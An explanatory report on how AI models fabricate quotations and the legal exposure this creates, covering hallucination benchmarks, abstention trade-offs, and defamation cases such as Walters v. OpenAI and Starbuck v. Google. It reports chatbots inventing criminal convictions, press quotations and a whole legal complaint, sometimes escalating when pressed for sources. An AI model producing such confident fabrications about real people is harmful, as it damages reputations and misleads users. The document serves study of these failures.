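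The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached 57% accuracy on this benchmark with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If those figures are right, it answered about 38% of all questions wrongly, a smaller share than GPT-5 did.

Developers also report hallucination rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Kalai's team cites the cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that these rates have fallen substantially since early models. The Claude card uses a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% confident, which seems too low a threshold for attributing a quotation to a real person.

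AI assistants almost never decline to answer questions about the news. In the BBC/EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they began searching the web. A low refusal rate is reasonable for the BBC/EBU questions, which covered the news in general and mostly had findable answers. The concern is that the assistants rarely expressed doubt in the answers they gave. One BBC evaluator complained about the lack of a simple "we don't know" in the summaries.

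In its daily tests of chatbots, Full Fact also found that several models omitted caveats and presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

ATTRIBENCH is the only test here that uses quotations, but it does not measure calibration. Berman and colleagues did not ask the models for confidence scores, state a penalty for errors or invite them to abstain. If a model answered a direct question without giving a name, they counted it as a task failure. The low accuracy scores therefore do not show how well models could withhold names they were unsure of if the prompt asked them to.

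### What hedging costs

The main objection to making a model say when it is unsure is that it becomes useless if it hedges or declines too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of general facts, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Someone who wants a quotation for a speech tonight may prefer an answer that is probably right to no answer.

The usefulness a model loses by abstaining depends on which answers it withholds. To measure this, the tester ranks the answers by confidence and plots a *selective-accuracy curve*, which shows accuracy against the share of answers kept, starting with the most confident. In the constructed example, accuracy is 60% for all 100 quotations, 67.5% for the 80 most confident answers and 75% for the top 40. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat and abstaining would remove answers at random.

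The *Nature* experiment gives two points on such a curve for each of four models. In the second condition, the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. These percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Answered normally | Right among those | Answered after the check | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
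| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%, removing about four wrong answers for every right one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was about three to one. This is a strong reply to the objection for factual questions, although a quarter of GPT-5's remaining answers were wrong. The gain would probably be smaller for famous misattributions, where both answers are likely to name the same wrong person.

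*KGHaluBench* offers similar evidence from two models with equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of its questions acceptably, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Almost all of the difference came from Llama's abstentions, which apparently did not reduce its number of right answers.

A test of whether a model abstains at the right times needs some questions the model should decline, such as requests for Einstein's remarks about the internet. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines *abstention precision* as the share of abstentions that were justified. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts have no genuine answer, and a model abstains on 40 prompts, including 24 of those 30. It has declined 80% of the prompts with no genuine answer, but its abstention precision is only 60%, because it also declined 16 prompts it could have attempted.

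An abstention can still be helpful. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. A model that can't recall Trudeau's exact words about the tariffs can summarise his position without quotation marks, give the date of the address and direct the user to the transcript.

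## Judging exposure to defamation claims

Every false quotation counts as an error in a test, but very few could support a defamation claim. Defamation law protects reputation, so a court considers how the words affected what people think of the person quoted. A model that changes Trudeau's "dumb" to "stupid" misquotes him but gives him no grounds to sue. An invented confession to a crime could be costly even if only a few people read it.

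### What a US claimant has to prove

The details vary by state, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant that would damage their reputation. A pure opinion doesn't qualify, but an opinion may imply a false fact.
2. The defendant published the statement, which only means that at least one other person received it.
3. The defendant was at fault. For a private person's claim, negligence (a lack of reasonable care) is often enough.
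4. The statement caused harm, such as lost business, a worse reputation or emotional distress. Some states presume harm from certain kinds of serious accusation.

Public figures have to prove a higher level of fault called *actual malice*. In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. Recklessness means having serious doubts about the statement's truth and publishing it anyway. The evidence has to be "clear and convincing", a stricter standard than more likely than not. When the defendant is a company, the claimant has to show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication.

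A head of government is a public figure, but a scientist who occasionally talks to reporters may not be. Some people count as public figures only in connection with a particular controversy. A misquoted scientist could therefore find it easier to prove defamation than a misquoted head of government.

The dead can't sue for libel, so false quotations from Churchill or Einstein create almost no exposure, however often they appear in memory tests. For living people, a company can make a rough estimate:

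damaging false quotations = answers × share quoting a living person × share of those quotations that are false × share of the false ones that damage a reputation

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a month, 5% contain one quotation attributed to a living person, 10% of those quotations are false, and 2% of the false ones are damaging. The assistant would then produce 100 damaging false quotations a month. The 2% is the hardest figure to estimate, because the published tests don't measure it. The total is also a poor guide to the cost of claims, since one fabricated confession may do more damage than the other 99 quotations together.

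### How a false quotation harms the speaker

In *Masson*, the Court described two ways an invented quotation can injure someone. The quotation may assert a damaging falsehood, such as a public official admitting to a conviction that never happened. It may also make the speaker seem to have an unpleasant trait or hold a view they don't hold. The Court's example of this second kind was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were "more popular than Jesus". If a magazine had invented that line, Lennon might have had a claim under California law whether or not the comparison was true.

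People find damaging quotations especially easy to believe when the speaker seems to condemn themselves. A critic who calls a scientist arrogant may be biased, but readers have less reason to doubt a boast in the scientist's own words.

An invented quotation can also make an expert look incompetent. In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, the media lawyer Mark Sableman (2026) describes a clickbait article that quoted him on libel. He never said the words, which misstated a basic point of libel law. Most readers would have missed the error, but a potential client who knew the subject might have hired someone else.

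### The *Masson* test

Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar should count as a knowing falsehood. The Supreme Court rejected this because journalists often reconstruct remarks from notes, and even a taped remark usually needs editing to be readable. The lower court had applied a more forgiving rule, which protected any "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected that rule too, because readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's own words.

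The Court settled on a test between these two positions. Deliberately changing a quotation amounts to knowing falsehood only if the change makes a material difference to the meaning, including what the manner of speaking conveys. The justices applied this to six passages from Malcolm's article:

| In the article | On the tapes | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues saw Masson as "like an intellectual gigolo" | They considered him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
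| Freud's house would have been "a place of sex, women, fun" | He praised its library and separately talked of great parties there | Yes, though this was a closer question |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" the name, and it was a return to his roots | No |
| He didn't know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He had said it because he believed it | Yes |
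| Analysts would call him the greatest "who ever lived" after Freud | He said that analysis "stands or falls with me now" | Yes |
| He was "the wrong man" to ask to stay silent out of honour | The request also offered to save face and perhaps get his job back | Yes |

The problem with the last passage was mainly what it left out. Much of what Malcolm printed was close to the tape, so a program that compared the two sentence by sentence might have found only small changes.

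Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, objected that under the Court's test "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." White argued that a reporter who knowingly prints words the speaker didn't use has already told a knowing falsehood, and that a jury should then decide whether it was libellous.

Masson lost his case even after the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second of two later trials found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel.

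The test gives different results for the three kinds of change that matter most in a model's output:

- **A harmless alteration.** A model has Trudeau call the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do" instead of "a very dumb thing to do". The meaning is the same, so the claim fails.
- **A reversal.** A minister says "I did not take the money", and the model drops "not". The change is material and turns a denial into a confession. Dropping "not" from "we will not raise taxes" is just as material, but it probably isn't defamatory, because planning a tax rise is not usually disgraceful.
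- **A pure invention.** There may be no original to compare, so the question is what the attribution does to the speaker's reputation. White gave the example of Malcolm inventing a remark by Masson about wearing contact lenses. It would be false, but no reasonable jury would call it libellous.

The alteration and fabrication rates from a quotation test are poor measures of legal exposure by themselves. A tester can add a column that marks damaging changes and have a lawyer review the marked quotations, along with a sample of the others.

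### Quotations that invent a crime

A false quotation can harm the person it is about as well as the supposed speaker. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who founded the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found examples in March 2023. *Large Libel Models*, published on the blog, reproduces his conversation with ChatGPT-3.5 about a man it calls R.R.

Volokh asked ChatGPT what R.R. had been accused of. The question's premise was true, because he and a co-author had publicly accused R.R. of a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud. ChatGPT correctly described an accusation of that kind, then added that R.R. had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2019. When Volokh asked for a source, ChatGPT changed the year to 2018 and added a charge of identity theft.

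Volokh then asked for quotations from the press. ChatGPT supplied one each from *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Washington Post*, all dated December 2018, and expanded the Reuters one into a full paragraph when asked. Volokh found neither the quotations nor any sign of a prosecution.

ChatGPT-4 made similar mistakes. Volokh asked it for newspaper articles, with quotations, about at least six real crimes by law professors. At least four of its six examples seemed bogus. In one, a named US attorney was quoted lamenting a professor's downfall after a conviction for tax fraud. The professor has the stronger complaint, because the invented remark makes the supposed crime seem real, while the attorney only appears to have made an ordinary comment about it.

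These experiments show that the problem existed but not how common it was. Volokh chose the prompts and ran only a few of them, and the models are long out of date. He also withdrew a follow-up result because his earlier questions might have influenced it, and a colleague who entered R.R.'s name did not get the false guilty plea. The experiments do show why a test should include follow-up questions, since ChatGPT invented its most convincing evidence only after Volokh pressed it for sources.

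### The US lawsuits

The main AI defamation suits in the United States mostly concern invented crimes and lawsuits. None depends on an invented quotation attributed to the claimant, so the suits only indirectly indicate how a court would treat one.

| Case | What the AI got wrong | Invented quotation? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | An embezzlement accusation | No, but ChatGPT invented the text of a legal complaint | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
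| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | A state lawsuit over deceptive sales | No, an invented lawsuit | Back in Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Participation in the Capitol riot | No | Dropped after a settlement in August 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Sexual assaults, a shooting and other crimes | No, but the complaint alleges invented sources | Google's motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
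| An Illinois suit against Google | A drug conviction and a life sentence for murder | No | Motion to dismiss pending, November 2025 |

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT generated a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, of embezzling from the foundation. It then generated the complete text of a fabricated complaint, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Walters was not a party to the real suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

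Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *Defamation in the AI Age*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes three independent grounds for the decision. Cason found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown fault, and that he could not recover damages. Walters had admitted in his deposition that he suffered no actual damages.

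Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in March 2025, has better evidence of harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that customers said they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general. No government had ever sued Wolf River. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* reports that the company probably isn't a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence.

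Most rulings in that case so far are about which court should hear it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a settlement letter in which Wolf River claimed to have lost $24.7 million in 2024. A federal judge found that Google had learned from this letter that it could move the case to federal court, and then waited too long to do so. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge sent the case back to state court in January. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether Google defamed the company.

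Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. He then sued Google in October, listing 22 false statements from August to October 2025.

Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide whether the claim could possibly succeed. Adams therefore did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence.

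The Illinois case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) describes the claimant as a public individual and reports that the parties expected a trial to take about a week if the suit survived.

### Whether readers take an answer as fact

Cason's reasoning depended heavily on what Riehl knew. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, had experience of ChatGPT making things up, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT had also first responded that it could not open the link to the suit. Cason held that under those conditions a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it.

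Many users know much less than Riehl did. If Wolf River's account is right, its customers believed Google's summary and took their business elsewhere. Adams also pointed out that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only proof that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

Quotation marks should make it harder to argue that no reader would take an assistant's answer as fact. In *Masson*, a jury could find that readers would take the quotations as the speaker's actual words because a magazine known for its fact-checking had presented the article as nonfiction. An assistant that presents an exact quotation with a date and a link gives a similar impression.

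The developers' best defence may be a disclaimer. In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings helped it on both whether the answer stated a fact and whether OpenAI was at fault. Walters's lawyers replied that a warning shouldn't excuse someone who keeps spreading falsehoods. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that they compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway.

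Law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that lawsuits over hallucinations have little future if such disclaimers are enough to prevent liability. *Walters* doesn't establish that they are, since it is one trial court's decision about an unusually sceptical reader. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what they said, how prominent they were and who saw them.

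Using a note next to a quotation to tell readers that the assistant found no source for it does more to correct the quotation than a general warning that "AI can make mistakes."

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's defamatory post. The protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop.

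A developer could argue that a model merely recombines text that other people wrote, in response to someone else's prompt. A plaintiff could respond that the model produced a new sentence, so the developer is at least partly responsible for it. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but the Court never ruled on the point.

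The counterargument seems stronger for fabricated quotations. If nobody ever said or published the words, it is hard to identify the other person who provided them. The developer has a better argument when its system copies a misquotation exactly from a news site and links to the page. Answers that combine genuine text from several sources into a false quotation, or attribute one person's words to another, fall between those cases.

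The leading cases have not resolved whether Section 230 protects text generated by a company's own model. According to Haynes Boone's summary, OpenAI argued in its first motion in *Walters* that Riehl did not understand the statement as defamatory, that a chatbot's output is not publication, and that Walters could not prove actual malice. Google's motion in Starbuck's suit concerned publication, actual malice and damages. A company that budgets for legal risk shouldn't assume that Section 230 will protect it.

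### What a known error rate proves

Cason rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes hallucinate. She reasoned that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since otherwise nobody could operate a language model without being liable for every error. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and did not challenge an OpenAI expert who called the company's precautions industry-leading.

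A better-prepared claimant could present that evidence. A program can compare a quotation with its source almost instantly, and in 2023 Volokh was already surprised that developers did not check whether their models' quotations were genuine. If competitors run such a check and the defendant doesn't, a private claimant has a plausible case for negligence. Goldman warns that relying on industry standards may favour the largest companies, because they set the standards everyone else has to meet.

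Actual malice is harder to prove from an error rate, because knowing that 12% of answers with quotations have serious problems is different from suspecting that a particular quotation is false. The argument for actual malice would be stronger if most of the relevant output were wrong. On ATTRIBENCH, about 69% of the names GPT-5.1 gave were wrong, so a developer who saw that result would know that any one of those attributions was probably false. But the benchmark covers many obscure authors, and it is unclear whether a court would treat knowledge of an average as awareness that a particular answer was probably false.

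Internal confidence scores could matter more than averages. Suppose a system gives a damaging quotation a 20% chance of being genuine and prints it without a warning. Although the score is not a person's state of mind, an employee who knew that the product routinely printed such quotations and approved it anyway would have to explain that decision.

In *Masson*, part of the evidence against Malcolm was that she had the tapes and no tight deadline, so she could have checked her quotations against them. A system is in a similar position when its prompt contains the source document, but not when it works from memory, because it then has no source to check against.

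### What an ignored complaint proves

A person who complains tells the company that a specific statement is false. Starbuck first complained publicly to Google in December 2023, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had been unable to fix the problem and had resigned. Starbuck then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on or around 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those letters.

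Google objected that the complaint doesn't reveal what was in the letters, that lawyers don't control what its models write, and that Starbuck hasn't explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams replied that discovery could answer these questions. It might show that the letters listed the same false claims and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but chose not to.

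The rest of Starbuck's evidence of malice is less convincing. He alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that it makes little sense to call the AI a habitual liar and then trust its confession. Adams called the theory "sensational" but allowed it for now. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this decision.

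Google has the better argument on this point. A model generates claims about its own design or audience the same way it generates any other text, and nothing suggests this one had access to usage records. Its precise number is no more reliable than a date in an invented quotation. The usage logs may show whether the number has any basis.

A complaint doesn't prove that a company could have prevented the next error. A model can produce the same false claim in new words, so blocking one sentence won't stop other versions. But a company that investigates, tries a fix and tests the result will look much better in court than one that never replies to the complaint.

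### The developer, the deployer and the publisher

A false quotation may involve three parties: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds a product with it, and an author or publisher that repeats the output. Google is both developer and deployer when its own model writes an AI Overview.

| Party | What it controls | Evidence of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, general safeguards, warnings to customers | It knew of a specific false claim, or left out a reasonable check |
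| Deploying company | Instructions, sources, display, complaint handling | It disabled a safeguard, hid the warnings or ignored complaints |
| Author or publisher | Whether to print the quotation, and in what form | It did not check the source, or had doubts and printed the words anyway |

A company that uses another firm's model can't inspect how the model was trained, but it can decide whether to publish a quotation without a source. Readers may also trust an answer more when it appears under the company's own brand. Courts have said little about how to divide responsibility between the two companies, so their contract should specify who keeps the logs and who answers complaints.

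People who repeat a defamatory statement are generally liable as if they had made it themselves. Commentary by the think tank AEI gives the example of a journalist who publishes a chatbot's false accusation in a newspaper. After *Walters*, the person accused has a slim chance of winning against the developer but a better one against the newspaper, because the newspaper presented the claim as its own reporting and its readers never saw the chatbot's warnings.

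The author and publisher would be the natural defendants in a claim over false quotations like those Rosenbaum and Vandermeersch published. An author who removes a chatbot's disclaimer can't rely on it. Each party's fault is judged separately. In *Masson*, the Supreme Court left the lower court to consider whether the magazine and the book's publisher had themselves acted with actual malice. The book's publisher had gone ahead with publication after learning of Masson's general complaint that the article was defamatory.

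### England and Germany

English law has no actual malice rule for public figures. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, and a business must show serious financial loss. The defendant must then prove that the statement was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest.

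A politician who could not prove what a developer knew might therefore do better suing in London than in Delaware. England's serious harm requirement would still exclude most false quotations, especially those that appeared once in a private conversation. A claim like Walters's, in which the only known reader disbelieved the statement and repeated it to nobody whose opinion mattered, would probably fail. An English judgment may also be of little use against a company with all its assets in the United States, because a 2010 US law stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet American free speech standards.

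A Munich court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. The claims were not false quotations, but the decision suggests that a court may treat a generated summary as the company's own statement rather than just a list of other people's pages. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling, so it may not be final.

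Liability may also change what assistants say. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that they will become more cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. The same caution could lead them to suppress real speakers' names more often, so a company that tightens its filters after a lawsuit should measure omissions as well as errors.

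### Complaints about accuracy

Data-protection law offers another remedy in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require organisations to keep personal data accurate and let people ask for corrections. A quotation attributed to a living person is personal data, so a false one may breach the accuracy requirement even if it does no serious harm to the person's reputation. Exemptions for journalism may protect a newspaper more than a chatbot operator.

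The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. A wrong birthday would rarely support a defamation claim, but it is still inaccurate personal data. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had murdered two of his children.

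Sableman's colleagues got the first false quotation removed, but the site then published a second one, which was closer to what he had written. The publisher refused to take it down until his colleagues invoked his rights under UK data-protection law. The rest of the misleading article stayed online.

Sableman's request shows that asking for a correction can be faster than suing for libel, at least when there is a page to correct. No court ruled on the request, so it isn't evidence that he would have won. A model is harder to correct than a page because the false statement may not be stored anywhere as a sentence. The developer may have to filter answers, add a reliable source or retrain the model, then check whether the quotation returns.

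### Records that matter in a dispute

The most useful record is a log of the whole conversation, including the prompts, the settings, the model version, any documents the model retrieved and the warnings the user saw. In *Walters*, the earlier answers helped OpenAI because they included signs that ChatGPT could not read the lawsuit. In *Starbuck*, logs could show how many people received each false statement. Logs contain private information, so a company should decide in advance how long to keep them and who can read them, and stop routinely deleting them once it expects a lawsuit.

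Claimants need their own evidence, and a screenshot of one sentence won't show whether the user asked for fiction or repeatedly pushed the model towards an accusation. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two people who had approached Starbuck about the claims would eventually have to be named and would probably have to testify. Wolf River's cancelled contracts are unusually good evidence because they connect the false statement to a specific loss.

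A company should also keep its error rates, along with the test questions, definitions and date of each test. A falling rate is evidence that the company took care, but a plaintiff could use a report of a serious problem that nobody acted on as evidence that the company knew about it. Avoiding tests to avoid bad results is also risky, because the company would then have little evidence that its precautions worked.

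For each complaint, the file should record the exact words, when the complaint arrived, who read it and what they did. After a fix, the company needs to ask the original question and variants of it many times. If a false quotation still appears in 5% of answers, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 independent tries. With 60 tries, that chance falls to about 5%.

Corrections need dates and exact wording as well. Where possible, the company should tell the people who received the false quotation, since changing future answers doesn't help someone who has already copied it into an article. Claimants should ask for a correction promptly and keep a copy of the request. Walters never made the retraction request that Georgia law required for punitive damages, so he could not have recovered them even with a stronger case.
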